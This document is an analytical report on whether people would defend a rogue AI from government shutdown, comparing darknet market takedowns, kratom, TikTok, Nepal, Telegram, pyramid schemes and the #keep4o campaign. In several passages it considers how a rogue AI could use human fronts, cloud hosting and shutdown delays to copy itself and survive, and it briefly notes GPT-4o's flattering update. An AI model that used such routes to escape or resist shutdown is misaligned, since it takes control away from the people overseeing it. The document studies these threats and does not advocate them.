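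Dream Market was the next market in line. In *Lost in the Dream?*, Van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018) examined all 220 vendors who registered on its forum in July and August 2017, using Grams to look up where they had sold before. Half came from AlphaBay, 8% had used both AlphaBay and Hansa, 2% came from Hansa alone, and 40% had no traceable history. Of the 131 vendors with a known past, two-thirds had kept both their name and their key. The rest had changed one or both but could still be traced.

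Vendors from AlphaBay arrived in large numbers straight after it closed, and most kept their identities. After the police announced that they had been running Hansa, the flow from AlphaBay levelled off, while the number of vendors with no history kept rising. Van Wegberg told The Next Web (2017) that the difference was striking. If many of the vendors with no history were old vendors under new names, they had given up their reviews and regular customers because they feared that the police could link them to their old identities. Van Wegberg and Verburgh compare this to a Michelin-starred restaurant that moves to another city and changes its name and phone number.

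But some of the vendors without a history may really have been new. Hansa was also small, so few vendors would likely have come from it anyway, and 220 vendors is a tiny number next to the 40,000 on AlphaBay. The study supports the claim that the sting made vendors more careful, but it can't show how many stopped selling.

IBTimes UK's *Illegal goods for sale on dark web markets see boost* reported in August 2017 that listings had risen by nearly 30% on some of the remaining sites, although sales appeared to be down. In November 2017, the University of Sydney's *A distributed resilience among darknet markets* said that demand seemed unchanged, but that further closures, extortion and attacks that flooded sites with traffic were putting the markets under growing pressure. Distrust made trading slower and riskier, but most people still wanted the drugs.

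### How quickly does the trade recover?

ElBahrawy and colleagues did the broadest study, using Bitcoin's public ledger instead of reviews. Working with the analytics firm Chainalysis, they grouped Bitcoin addresses that seemed to belong to the same person and followed payments to and from 31 markets between 2011 and 2019. After a closure, total trading volume recovered in nine days on average, with a median of three. Within five days, the number of regular traders using another market had reached 85% of the number expected.

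Users who moved also tended to go to the same market. On average, one market received 66% of them, usually one of the largest or one that already shared many users with the closed site. Nobody had to organise this, because each person wanted to be where the other buyers and sellers were, and forums and news sites made it fairly easy to guess where that would be. The median user who moved had traded $3,883, about ten times the $387 traded by the median user who didn't. So the heaviest users, who had the strongest reason to defend a market, were also the most likely to move to another one.

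| Study | What it tracked | Disruption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soska and Christin | Sales estimated from reviews on 16 markets | Silk Road, 2013 | Sales well above the old level in under four months |
| Soska and Christin | The same | Onymous, 2014 | Sales back to more than half within weeks |
| Décary-Hétu and Giommoni | Reviews and dealer names on five markets | Onymous, 2014 | Sales fell for nine weeks, then passed the old level |
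| *The recovery of online drug markets* | Vendor names on 39 markets | Onymous and the Evolution scam | 627 and 910 fewer vendors |
| van Wegberg and Verburgh | 220 new vendors on Dream Market | AlphaBay and Hansa, 2017 | 40% had no traceable past |
| ElBahrawy and colleagues | Bitcoin payments on 31 markets | 24 closures | Volume back in nine days on average |

The studies that found recovery times of three days and nine weeks measured different things. ElBahrawy and colleagues pooled closures of all sizes, including scams as well as raids, and a small market can close without much effect on the total. From late 2015 their total also includes the Russian Hydra, a huge market that was still open when the study ended, which would partly offset any fall elsewhere. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni looked at one unusually large operation. Different measurements also explain the gap between 85% of regular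 users moving and 8% of dealers moving, since somebody can change their name on a market but keep the same Bitcoin wallet. The nine-week figure is probably the better guide to a big, well-publicised raid.

*The network of online stolen data markets* (2023) mapped how vendors moved between sites selling stolen data and found that their routes before a police operation predicted their routes afterwards.

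### Takedowns in 2025 and 2026

Police have continued to close large markets. In June 2025 they shut Archetyp, a drug market that had run for more than five years. It had about 3,200 vendors, over 600,000 users and at least €250 million in total sales, according to *Darknet Trading Platform 'Archetyp Market' Shut Down* (Riehle, 2025). Global Initiative's *An archetypal drug market* reports more than 17,000 listings on the site, including fentanyl and counterfeit medication.

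Police have since put more effort into finding the users. In November 2026 Europol and the US Justice Department announced 354 arrests under Operation TorNado, which had run since May 2025. *Markt dicht, jacht open, 354 darkwebaanhoudingen* (Lahousse, 2026) says the operation targeted buyers and vendors from five markets that had already closed, including Archetyp. The arrests show that moving to a new site doesn't erase the records on the old one. But even if all 354 people had used Archetyp, they would be about 0.06% of its users.

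Darknet markets still take in large sums. CybersecAsia reports an estimate that they received nearly $2.6 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Illicit Crypto Activity Hits Record $158bn in 2025* cites another firm's estimate that such flows rose by 20% that year. These firms regularly revise their figures as they identify more addresses, so the direction of change is more reliable than the amounts.

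*How to Disrupt a Market* (2026) notes that closed sites return under other names, so it models attacks on ratings and deliveries instead. It finds that disrupting some deliveries makes the market less efficient and lowers sellers' earnings.

### Why users stay

Silk Road's founder presented the site as a political project. He told Forbes in August 2013 that Silk Road and its users had won the war on drugs. If most users had shared his politics, more of them might have defended the site.

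Surveys suggest that people came to darknet markets mainly because they offered a better way to buy drugs. Monica Barratt, Jason Ferris and Adam Winstock surveyed drug users in Britain, Australia and the United States in late 2012. Depending on the country, 75% to 89% of those who had bought from Silk Road cited its wider range of drugs, 72% to 77% better quality, 67% to 69% convenience, and 60% to 65% vendor ratings. Lower prices weren't among the most common reasons. The survey was voluntary and took place before the first raid, so it explains why people started using Silk Road better than why they carried on elsewhere.

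Perceived safety seems to matter too. In a later survey by Barratt and colleagues, people reported fewer threats and less violence when buying through darknet markets than when buying from friends, known dealers or strangers. Marie Claire Van Hout and Tim Bingham interviewed 20 Silk Road users, who similarly talked about the reviews and their relief at not meeting dealers in person. A raid makes the online trade feel less safe, but the alternative may still be buying from a stranger in person.

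Some users supported darknet markets for political reasons, but that support faded. Rasmus Munksgaard and Jakob Demant analysed posts on market forums from 2011 to 2015 and found that most were about drugs, deliveries and vendors. Libertarian talk about the right to be left alone became more common until the end of 2013, when the police seized Silk Road, and then declined abruptly. Sales kept growing after that, so the trade clearly didn't depend on users' political support.

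These reasons apply to almost any large darknet market. A user who values choice, reviews and not having to meet a dealer can find all three on another site, so they have little reason to take risks for the one police shut down.

### The campaign to free Ross Ulbricht

These raids led to only one lasting political campaign, which was for Silk Road's founder, Ulbricht. A New York jury convicted him on seven charges in February 2015, including drug trafficking and money laundering. Before sentencing, he wrote to the judge, Katherine Forrest, that he had been naive and regretted creating the site, and asked her to "please leave me my old age". The minimum sentence was 20 years, but on 29 May she gave him two life sentences plus 40 years, without parole, and ordered him to forfeit about $184 million.

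His mother, Lyn Ulbricht, began raising money for his defence soon after his arrest and ran Free Ross, the campaign to free him. Roger Ver, an early Bitcoin investor, donated more than $150,000. The campaign then focused on the length of the sentence, arguing that nobody should die in prison for running a website, particularly a first-time offender. One of Silk Road's biggest vendors, known as SuperTrips, had received ten years.

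This argument attracted people who had no interest in buying drugs online. The retired federal judge Nancy Gertner, the Drug Policy Alliance and a group of former police officers opposed to prohibition supported his appeal against the sentence. Libertarians saw him as a victim of the state, and many Bitcoin owners felt they owed him something because Silk Road had given the currency one of its first practical uses. But an appeals court upheld the sentence in 2017, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2018.

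After that, only a president could release him. An online petition for clemency collected more than 600,000 signatures. In December 2021, a group of cryptocurrency holders raised about $12 million and spent roughly half of it on a digital collection of his artwork, partly to fund the campaign.

His opponents also had serious arguments. At the trial, prosecutors presented evidence that he had paid for several murders, none of which appear to have happened. The New York prosecutors didn't charge him over these payments, and prosecutors in Maryland dropped a separate charge in 2018, but Judge Forrest took the evidence into account. She also heard from parents whose sons had died after taking drugs bought on Silk Road.

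The campaign to free Ross Ulbricht succeeded when it found a candidate who wanted its supporters' votes. In May 2024, Donald Trump spoke at the convention of the Libertarian Party, whose presidential nominee had won about 1.9 million votes in 2020. Members of the audience held up "Free Ross" signs, and Trump promised that on his first day in office he would commute Ulbricht's sentence to time served. On 21 January 2025, the day after his inauguration, he granted a full pardon instead, which he said was in honour of Ulbricht's mother and the libertarian movement. Ulbricht had spent more than 11 years in prison.

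The Free Ross campaign sought and won a man's release, but Silk Road stayed closed, and by then its former customers had been buying elsewhere for over a decade. A campaign to reopen the site would have lost the support of the judge, the police officers and probably most of the people who signed. Free Ross was also slow, since it started in 2013 and depended on an election in 2024. A pardon 11 years later would matter little to a government trying to eradicate a rogue AI, unless the government was still looking for copies.

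Ulbricht's pardon matters more for a rogue AI's human fronts. Someone facing prison for running a front company might hope that a sympathetic campaign could get them out, especially if their sentence looked excessive. Their supporters could truthfully say they were only asking for mercy. But freeing the front wouldn't necessarily help the AI, and a front who wanted clemency would have good reason to disown the AI, as Ulbricht disowned Silk Road.

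### Would a rogue AI's users move on too?

Demand for drugs has continued after the markets that supplied them closed, and demand for whatever a rogue AI sold would probably continue after its shutdown. This would be less of a problem than it is for drug police, because heroin is still harmful when a customer buys it from a new site. The danger of a translation bought from a rogue AI comes mainly from the supplier, so a customer could avoid it by switching to a lawful company.

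Whether users moved peacefully would depend on whether they had another service to move to. Darknet markets are nearly interchangeable, and most closures left at least two alternatives. Their history is therefore weak evidence about customers who couldn't get the same thing elsewhere, or about workers and attached users, who would find a rogue AI harder to replace.

Market users also stay quiet for fear of incriminating themselves, so their silence doesn't show that they didn't care. The same fear would restrain people who knowingly traded with an openly rogue AI, if the law made that an offence. It would restrain customers of an apparently lawful company that turned out to be a front for one much less, because they could complain without admitting to an offence.

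After a raid, users would also have to decide whether a returning service was genuine. A rogue AI could sign its messages with a cryptographic key, as vendors do, but a government that had seized one of its servers might have the key too. Police ran Hansa for 27 days without its users noticing. A rogue AI's customers might not mind an impostor if the translations were good, but workers and fronts would risk their money or their freedom by replying to one.

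## When have users made a government back down?

Most users of closed file-sharing sites and darknet markets moved elsewhere, but some bans have failed or gone unenforced while millions of people still wanted what was banned. American officials dropped an emergency ban on a herbal drug and did not enforce a law against TikTok, Nepal reversed a ban on social media within days, and Russia gave up its first attempt to block the messaging app Telegram. In each case the users had help from a company, from legislators or from a wider political crisis. Two investment schemes, one in Russia and one in Colombia, had more devoted defenders than any of these, but the defenders did not save them.

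### Kratom

Kratom is the leaf of a Southeast Asian tree, and Americans take it as a powder, a capsule or a drink. Small doses act as a stimulant and larger ones more like an opioid. Many people use it for chronic pain or to stay off stronger opioids such as heroin. The Federalist (2017), a conservative magazine, reported an estimate, based on vendors' sales, that three to five million Americans had tried it.

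On 31 August 2016 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) announced that it would put kratom's two main active chemicals in Schedule I, the strictest legal category, which also includes heroin. Keeping kratom at home would then have broken federal law. The agency was using an emergency power for cases of "imminent hazard to the public safety", so it had to give only 30 days' notice and didn't have to invite public comment. No court could review the order.

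The evidence for such a strong measure was thin. DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2016) cited a rise in calls to poison centres from 26 in 2010 to 263 in 2015, and 30 deaths linked to kratom. About a third of the calls over those years also involved other substances. Nine of the deaths were in Sweden, from a product that also contained another opioid.

The kratom case is the closest of these to an urgent safety measure against a rogue AI. An agency responsible for public safety said the danger was immediate, and it had the legal power to act within weeks. It withdrew the notice on 13 October. According to The Federalist, a spokesman said the agency had never done this before.

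A users' group, the American Kratom Association, organised the opposition with a trade group, the Botanical Education Alliance. The association's *More Than 26,000 Petition President Trump To Stop DEA's War* lists a march at the White House, a survey of 6,150 users and a petition with more than 142,000 signatures. The White House replied to the petition in *Please do not make kratom Schedule I substance* that the president's office had no role in these decisions. The campaign had more success with Congress, where 28 Democrats and 23 Republicans in the House signed a letter asking for a delay. Several senators, including Orrin Hatch, who had chaired the Napster hearings, asked for one in their own letters. Drug Policy Alliance's *Kratom Prohibition Could Go Into Effect as Soon as Today* reports that the group's supporters sent legislators over 60,000 messages. Susan Ash, the association's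 founder, heard about the withdrawal from its lobbyist. She told Phoenix New Times, in *Kratom Ban Dead for Now*, that the DEA started to take the campaign seriously "once Congress got involved".

These legislators could help without calling kratom safe, which would have been a much greater political risk. The Office of Rep. Hank Johnson's *Rep. Johnson applauds DEA decision to withdraw kratom ban* (2016) includes a letter from two congressmen to the attorney general, mostly about procedure. They argued that Congress had created the emergency power for newly invented "designer drugs", that kratom had a history going back centuries, and that the poison-centre data didn't show that kratom alone had caused the calls. They asked for the ordinary process, with public comment and a hearing.

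The DEA gave a similar reason for retreating. It wrote in the Federal Register's *Withdrawal of Notice of Intent to Temporarily Place Mitragynine and 7-Hydroxymitragynine* (2016) that it wanted to consider the numerous comments it had received and had asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to speed up a scientific review. But the health department had told the DEA in May that it did not object to the ban, and little new evidence about kratom appeared between August and October. The public reaction is therefore the best explanation for the change, although nobody can separate the users' part in it from the legislators'.

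The DEA never revived its plan to ban the leaf. An estimated 1.7 million Americans used kratom in 2021. Manufacturers began to sell much stronger products containing concentrated 7-hydroxymitragynine (7-OH), one of the two chemicals in the 2016 notice. Cara (2026) reports in *The DEA Is Cracking Down on Kratom* that at least six people in Los Angeles died of overdoses linked to such products in September and October 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Temporary Control of 7-Hydroxymitragynine (7-OH) and Related Substances* (2026) explains that when the DEA turned to its emergency power again in July 2026, it targeted these concentrates and exempted ordinary leaf. This time, the American Kratom Association supported a ban on the synthetic products.

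By then the trade had grown and had its own influence. *The Kratom Conundrum* (Venini, 2026) describes a New York Times investigation that found the administration softened its position on another kratom-related opioid, MGPI, after industry lobbying and donations to Republicans. In August, the DEA had banned MGPI in any amount. Its order of 4 December sets a threshold instead, according to EconoTimes (2026). The donations may not have caused the change, but the case suggests that a reprieve can give a trade time to become harder to regulate.

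The kratom case is a weaker comparison for a rogue AI in two ways. Kratom was legal under federal law, so its users could sign petitions under their own names and tell reporters how it had helped them. The danger also grew slowly, and the DEA could return ten years later with a narrower rule, whereas a rogue AI might use even a six-week delay to copy itself. Its defenders could still make the same procedural argument, asking only for a hearing and better evidence.

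### TikTok

American officials feared that the Chinese government could use TikTok, through its Chinese owner ByteDance, to collect Americans' data or influence what they saw. TikTok claimed 170 million American users. Pew Research Center's *8 facts about Americans and TikTok* (2026) reports lower use, at 37% of adults and 63% of those under 30. Most users come for entertainment. The most active quarter of adult users post 98% of the public videos, so only a small minority of users earn a living from the app.

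TikTok first tried to organise its users in March 2024, when the House of Representatives was considering a bill to ban the app unless its owner, ByteDance, sold it. TikTok used the app to tell users to call their representatives and help them find the number. So many people called that some offices stopped answering the phone. The committee in charge of the bill approved it by 50 votes to none the same day, and several legislators said the calls showed the influence they were worried about. The full House passed the bill by 352 votes to 65, and a version of it became law that April.

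The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025, two days before its deadline, and TikTok shut off its US service on the evening of 18 January. Many users had already started moving to RedNote, which gained more than 700,000 users in two days. RedNote is also a Chinese app, so the move did not solve the security problem. TikTok came back after about 14 hours because President-elect Donald Trump promised to delay the ban.

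Trump kept delaying the TikTok ban for a year. Movieguide's *How Americans' Feelings About TikTok Ban Changed* cites a Fox News report that the law permitted a single 90-day extension, and that he had exceeded it by the summer of 2025. The dispute ended in January 2026, when TikTok agreed to put its American business into a new venture backed largely by non-Chinese investors.

Users' calls clearly failed to stop the law. Whether public opinion helped to stop its enforcement is harder to say. Pew asked Americans four times whether the government should ban TikTok:

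| Survey | Support a ban | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 50% | 22% | 28% |
| October 2023 | 38% | 27% | 35% |
| August 2024 | 32% | 28% | 39% |
| Early 2025 | 34% | 32% | 33% |

Most of the fall in support for a TikTok ban came before TikTok asked anyone to call Congress. Opposition grew more slowly and never passed a third. By early 2025, about as many people opposed the ban as supported it, and another third had no settled view, so a president who ignored the law would have had roughly equal numbers for and against him. The share of Americans who saw TikTok as a threat to national security also fell, from 59% to 49%, according to Net Influencer's *Support for TikTok Ban Down 16 Percent in Two Years*. TechSpot's *TikTok ban loses momentum* reports that nearly half of the ban's opponents worried about people who rely on the app, so some of them were thinking of other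 people's losses.

Trump also had his own reasons. He had tried to ban TikTok in 2020, but he joined it during the 2024 campaign and later said he had a "warm spot" for the app because he had won young voters. Exit polls showed that he had lost them, though by less than before. Jeff Yass, a large Republican donor, owned a stake in ByteDance through his firm, and the sale became part of wider trade talks with China. Users probably mattered mainly because a president could imagine them as grateful voters, which is close to what Culpepper and Thelen mean by platform power.

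The year of non-enforcement is the most relevant part of the TikTok case for a rogue AI. One official can decline to carry out a shutdown even after a legislature and a supreme court have approved it. The way the dispute ended is much less relevant. TikTok's owner could sell it, so users could keep the app while the government obtained a change of control. Nobody could sell a rogue AI, and even if someone did, the buyer could not show that it now obeyed them.

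### Nepal

Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms, including Facebook, YouTube and X, on 4 September 2025. It said the companies had failed to register with the authorities as required by law. The ban affected a large part of the population at once, including shopkeepers who sold through Facebook and families who used the apps to talk to relatives working abroad.

On 8 September young people marched on parliament in Kathmandu, and the police opened fire, killing 19. The cabinet met that evening and lifted the ban, but the next day crowds set fire to politicians' homes and the prime minister, KP Sharma Oli, resigned. International IDEA's *Nepal* (2025) gives a final toll of at least 73 deaths.

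No other government backed down so quickly or completely, but the ban was only part of the reason. In the weeks before it, young Nepalis had been sharing pictures of politicians' children enjoying expensive holidays and clothes, and many people took the ban as an attempt to silence them. The protests grew after the apps came back, which suggests that losing the apps wasn't the main complaint. AP News' *Nepal’s prime minister resigns as protests against the government and corruption* (2025) describes tens of thousands of people still on the streets after Oli resigned. By then they were also angry about the killings. The communications minister told reporters that the government didn't regret the ban and had lifted it because protesters were using it as a "pretext", as The Record's *Nepal lifts social media ban after deadly youth protests* (2025) reports. He had an interest in saying so, but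 the growth of the protests after the ban was lifted partly supports him.

Nepal's earlier ban on TikTok alone did not cause an uprising. The government blocked the app in November 2023 and kept it blocked for nine months, until the company agreed to follow local law. Users could still reach every other platform, and the government wasn't facing a national scandal at the time.

Nepal therefore gives little reason to think that people would fight for one particular service. As the cute cat theory suggests, a wide block can anger people who had no interest in the original dispute. A government that switched off many ordinary services to contain a rogue AI might provoke similar protests, particularly if it was already unpopular, but most of the protesters would have gained nothing from the AI.

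### Telegram

Russia has tried to block Telegram twice. In April 2018 a court approved a block because the company refused to give the security service the keys to its users' messages. The state said it needed them to investigate terrorism. Telegram kept moving its traffic to new addresses at Amazon and Google, so Roskomnadzor, the internet regulator, blocked millions of those addresses. Shops, games and other websites that used them stopped working, but Telegram mostly still worked. Thousands of people rallied in Moscow against the block, and many more installed a VPN or another tool to get around it.

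Russia's regulator lifted its block on Telegram in June 2020, saying that the app's founder, Pavel Durov, was willing to help fight terrorism. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), Telegram then became Russian officials' favourite messenger, which started rumours of a deal between Durov and the security service. Technical failure explains the reversal better than protest does, because the block had never worked properly and the rally had taken place two years earlier. Users did help to make the block pointless by staying on the app.

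The second attempt began in August 2025, when Russia blocked calls on Telegram. In February 2026 Roskomnadzor slowed the whole app. bne IntelliNews' *Russia begins gradual blocking of Telegram* (2026) reports that the official reason was Telegram's failure to act against fraud and crime. By mid-March Roskomnadzor had started to block the app outright, and Russian media expected a full block on 1 April.

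Russia had much better equipment by this time. A 2019 law required internet providers to install filters controlled by the regulator. These filters examine the traffic itself, so they can identify an app even after it changes its address, and they can slow one service without blocking many others hosted by Amazon. The regulator had already used them on Twitter in 2021. Russia also had a replacement for Telegram ready, a messenger called MAX that the internet company VK launched in 2025. The Carnegie Endowment notes that officials' attitude to Telegram changed abruptly.

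The political risk was also lower in 2018, when Moscow's authorities permitted the rally. Since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russian courts have sent people to prison for criticising the army, and a large demonstration about a messaging app would be very dangerous to organise. Some users complained anyway. The Kyiv Independent's *What Russia's push to ban Telegram means for its economy* quotes one who replied to the regulator's Women's Day greeting by asking why it was blocking the internet.

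Officials' own reliance on Telegram didn't stop the state from restricting it either, as Meduza's *Telegram is one of the last messaging apps in Russia* (2026) points out. In March, Ukraine's foreign intelligence service claimed that many Russian officials were avoiding the state messenger, MAX, on their own phones, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia blocks Telegram sooner than expected while officials avoid state messenger* (2026). Ukraine has a motive to embarrass them, but the claim is plausible.

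A rogue AI that rented space from large cloud companies might be as hard to block as Telegram was in 2018, because blocking it could harm thousands of unrelated businesses. Those businesses would then have a reason to complain.

### MMM and DMG

People who invest in a pyramid scheme can lose their savings, whereas file sharers lost only free music. These investors are the best available comparison for the holders of a rogue AI's token, and a fairly good one for the people it employs.

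MMM, a Russian company run by Sergei Mavrodi, sold shares to the public in 1994 and set their price itself. It used money from new investors to pay anyone who wanted to sell. The price rose from about $1 to as much as $50 in a few months, and the company claimed to have five to ten million shareholders. *Firm Offers Public Huge Returns, But Government Calls it Illegal*, in The Christian Science Monitor, quotes a pensioner who had bought 200 shares in April. She said that she and others didn't believe in the government, "but we believe in MMM". At the highest price, her shares would have been worth about $10,000 on paper.

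The scheme collapsed that July. Russia had no law against such schemes, so the authorities arrested Mavrodi for tax evasion. Investors blamed the state for their losses. Mavrodi declared himself a candidate for parliament while he was in jail, and on 30 October, three weeks after his release, he won a by-election near Moscow with nearly 27% of the vote. His two closest rivals had about 14% each, according to The Moscow Times' *MMM's Mavrodi Voted Into Duma*. He admitted that he stood mainly because members of parliament were immune from prosecution.

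The Moscow Times' *Mavrodi Won But Russia Lost* repeats a report that about 24% of the district's electorate held MMM shares, and interprets the result as a vote for a government bailout. But Mavrodi won only 27% of the votes cast. Unless turnout was nearly 90%, which is very unlikely in a by-election, he got fewer votes than there were shareholders, so some shareholders must have stayed at home or voted for somebody else. He won because the opposition was split among eleven other candidates.

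Soon after the election, Mavrodi stopped buying back shares. The Moscow Times' *Furious Investors Turn on Mavrodi* reports that thousands of investors waiting outside his headquarters threw bottles and shouted "Thief!" It was the first time since July that they had turned on him instead of the state. Parliament took more than 11 weeks to admit him, and he visited it once in his first year. He lost his immunity in 1996 and avoided arrest until 2003. His voters had protected him for a while, but they got no general bailout and MMM never paid them back.

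DMG, a Colombian company, offered returns of up to 300% over six months through prepaid cards and attracted about 200,000 investors. The financial regulator ordered it to close in September 2007. According to a leaked American embassy cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*, DMG challenged the order, changed its name and kept operating, and officials were then reluctant to try again. The regulator's legal defeat let DMG operate for more than another year without investors having to protest.

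The government finally acted in November 2008 because a different scheme had stopped paying its investors, who rioted. *Colombia declares emergency over investment scams* (Kraul, 2008) reports that some stormed offices and threatened to lynch the managers. On 17 November President Álvaro Uribe declared a state of emergency, which gave the police wider powers of arrest and seizure, and they closed 59 DMG offices.

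Thousands of DMG's investors marched in Bogotá to defend it. Many of them distrusted banks, whose fees could leave a small saver with less money after a year. Supporters quoted in Global Voices' *Colombia* (2008) thought any collapse would be the government's fault. After police in Panama caught the founder, David Murcia Guzmán, the protests became violent. *DMG protests continue* (Alsema, 2008) describes looting and a curfew in one town, and farmers in the south who threatened to go back to growing coca unless the authorities released Murcia.

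The government didn't give way. It promised to repay investors from the money it had seized, starting with those who had put in the least, and in December it extended the emergency in the south. Many victims kept blaming the state. According to another embassy cable, also in Scoop's *Cablegate*, even people queuing for their refunds protested.

In both countries, investors blamed whoever had stopped the payments. DMG was still paying when the police arrived, so its customers could believe that it would have kept paying forever. MMM's investors stopped believing in Mavrodi only when he refused to buy their shares himself. A government that shut down a rogue AI while it was paying people on time would probably be blamed too, and couldn't easily prove that the money would have run out. If the AI had a real business, the money might not have run out, which would give its workers a stronger grievance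 than DMG's investors had.

### Reversals are easier to find than quiet closures

These cases are a poor guide to how often users win, because a government that backs down after a march gets more international news coverage than one that closes a service without much trouble. Suppose governments close 100 popular services and reverse five of the decisions. If reporters write about all five reversals but only ten of the other 95 cases, a researcher who relies on their reports will find five reversals among 15 cases and may conclude that users win a third of the time, when the true figure is 5%.

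India's ban on TikTok is an easily overlooked case in which the government did not back down. India blocked the app and 58 others in June 2020, after a deadly border clash with Chinese troops. TikTok had perhaps 200 million users there, about twice as many as in the United States at the time. Some of them had made a living from it, and they moved to Instagram and YouTube.

The DEA's uses of its emergency power come closer to a full list of cases. The agency has used the power on numerous substances, and it said its withdrawal on kratom in 2016 was the first. In 2018 it used the same power to ban a whole class of chemicals related to fentanyl. Congress extended that ban several times and made it permanent in 2025. People who used those drugs had little public sympathy and, like darknet buyers, would have had to admit to a crime to object.

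### What separated success from failure

| Case and stated danger | Who gained | How they resisted | Result | What else mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kratom, 2016: abuse and deaths | People with pain or addiction, sellers | Petition, march, messages to Congress | DEA withdrew the ban in six weeks | Skipped procedure, thin evidence |
| TikTok, 2024–26: Chinese influence | Viewers, creators, investors | Phone calls | Law passed, then a year of non-enforcement and a sale | The president's interests, trade talks |
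| Nepal, 2025: unregistered platforms | Most internet users | Mass protest | Ban lifted in five days | Corruption, police killings |
| Telegram, 2018–20: terrorism | Users, later officials | Evasion, a rally | Block failed | Crude filters |
| Telegram, 2025–26: fraud and crime | Users, officials | Evasion, complaints | Restrictions went ahead | Better filters, a state rival, fear of prison |
| MMM, 1994: tax evasion | Investors, the founder | Protests, votes | Founder won a seat, scheme failed | No law against such schemes |
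| DMG, 2008: illegal investment scheme | Investors | Marches, riots | Closure went ahead | Another scheme's collapse |

The number of users explains very little about whether a government backs down. TikTok's 170 million users couldn't stop a bill, while a few million kratom users stopped an emergency ban. Anger doesn't explain much either, since DMG's investors rioted and lost. Kratom's users had a product that was still legal, a sympathetic story about pain and addiction, and allies in both parties. They also faced a single agency, which could reverse its decision without a vote.

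Officials also found it easier to back down when they didn't have to admit they had been wrong about the danger. The DEA said it wanted more evidence, Trump could wait for a buyer, and Roskomnadzor accepted Durov's offer to help against terrorism. Colombia had no such option with DMG, because a pyramid scheme that stays partly open only takes in more victims. A rogue AI would be more like DMG, since nobody could promise that it would behave better.

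The outcome also depended on how obvious the danger was. Americans disagreed about whether TikTok or kratom was dangerous. Colombians had just watched another scheme ruin its investors, so the government could point to what would happen if it waited. A rogue AI that had already caused a disaster would be in DMG's position. If it had so far only sold cheap translations, its case would be closer to kratom's, and officials would have to ask people to give up something useful because of a harm most of them had never seen.

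Even the successful campaigns mostly won delays. Kratom users kept access to the leaf, but the sellers of concentrates eventually faced another emergency order, and TikTok's American business had to change hands. If a rogue AI's defenders did as well as the kratom campaign, they would probably get a review and a few months' delay. That delay could be more serious than it was for kratom, because the AI could copy itself in the meantime.

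## Do people already defend AI systems from shutdown?

After OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, people campaigned to get it back and succeeded within about a day. Many of them described the model as a friend, so their campaign is better evidence of how people attached to an AI would respond to its shutdown than the behavior of file sharers, drug buyers or investors in a pyramid scheme.

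### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Many users liked its warmth, though in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model flatter people excessively. On 7 August 2025 the company launched GPT-5 and took GPT-4o away from most users with very little notice.

Within hours, people were posting petitions and farewells, many under the hashtag #keep4o. One student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed its decision within 24 hours after requests from paying customers. Only paying customers got the model back, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

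OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT about six months after bringing it back. It announced the 13 February retirement on 29 January 2026, explaining that it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to adapt and preferred its conversational style (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI said it had since made its newer models warmer and easier to customise, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

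OpenAI didn't say how many people that was, but 0.1% of every 100 million daily users is 100,000 people. If the figure counts free users, it also understates GPT-4o's popularity among the paying users who could still choose it. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users.

The second campaign to keep GPT-4o was bigger than the first, but it failed. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting peaked around the model's retirement in February, when hardly anyone still chose it, according to OpenAI's figure. People who only mildly preferred GPT-4o had probably stopped using it by then, leaving a smaller group who cared a great deal.

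The campaign's size therefore doesn't explain why OpenAI reversed its decision the first time. The August change affected everyone who relied on the default model, and OpenAI could satisfy its subscribers simply by putting the old model back in the menu. By February it had a replacement that most users accepted, and it gave two weeks' notice.

Some users also tried to keep GPT-4o by building their own versions of it, as *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported three days before the retirement. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirmed that the retired models would remain in the API, the paid service developers use to connect their own software to a model. But Wu notes that on 17 February OpenAI also withdrew the API version that had followed ChatGPT's updates, so anyone rebuilding their companion had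 to use an older GPT-4o.

### Attachment or dependence?

Whether a replacement could have satisfied the protesters depends on why they wanted GPT-4o. Three researchers have sorted the protesters' posts in ways that help separate attachment from practical dependence.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts. About 27% expressed attachment, 13% described practical dependence, and 6% did both. One creative professional called the model's removal "a huge blow to business". Another user, who had named their companion Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Most posts fitted none of Lai's categories.

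In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) sorted 150 posts from 8 and 9 August by main subject. Attachment was the main subject of 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Naito attributes the gap to cultural differences in how people think about themselves and their relationships, but 150 posts found by keyword can't establish that.

| Analysis | Posts | Attachment | Practical dependence |
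|---|---|---|---|
| Naito | 150, first two days | 58% | 5% |
| Lai | 1,482, first nine days | 27% | 13% |
| Wu | 57,419 readable posts, eight months | 15% | 5% |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because each researcher defined the categories differently. Wu counted only posts that gave an explicit reason for keeping the model, and most didn't give one. Still, attachment was more common than dependence in all three studies. The two also overlapped, as 63% of the posts in which people valued the model's personalised help or their history of working with it also mentioned trust or their relationship with it.

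These studies explain why people joined the campaign, but they don't show what most GPT-4o users thought. Wu's collection is large, but it came from only a few thousand people, with an average of about ten posts per account. Wu used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts, and has so far published checks of only one part of that sorting, on a sample of 200 posts.

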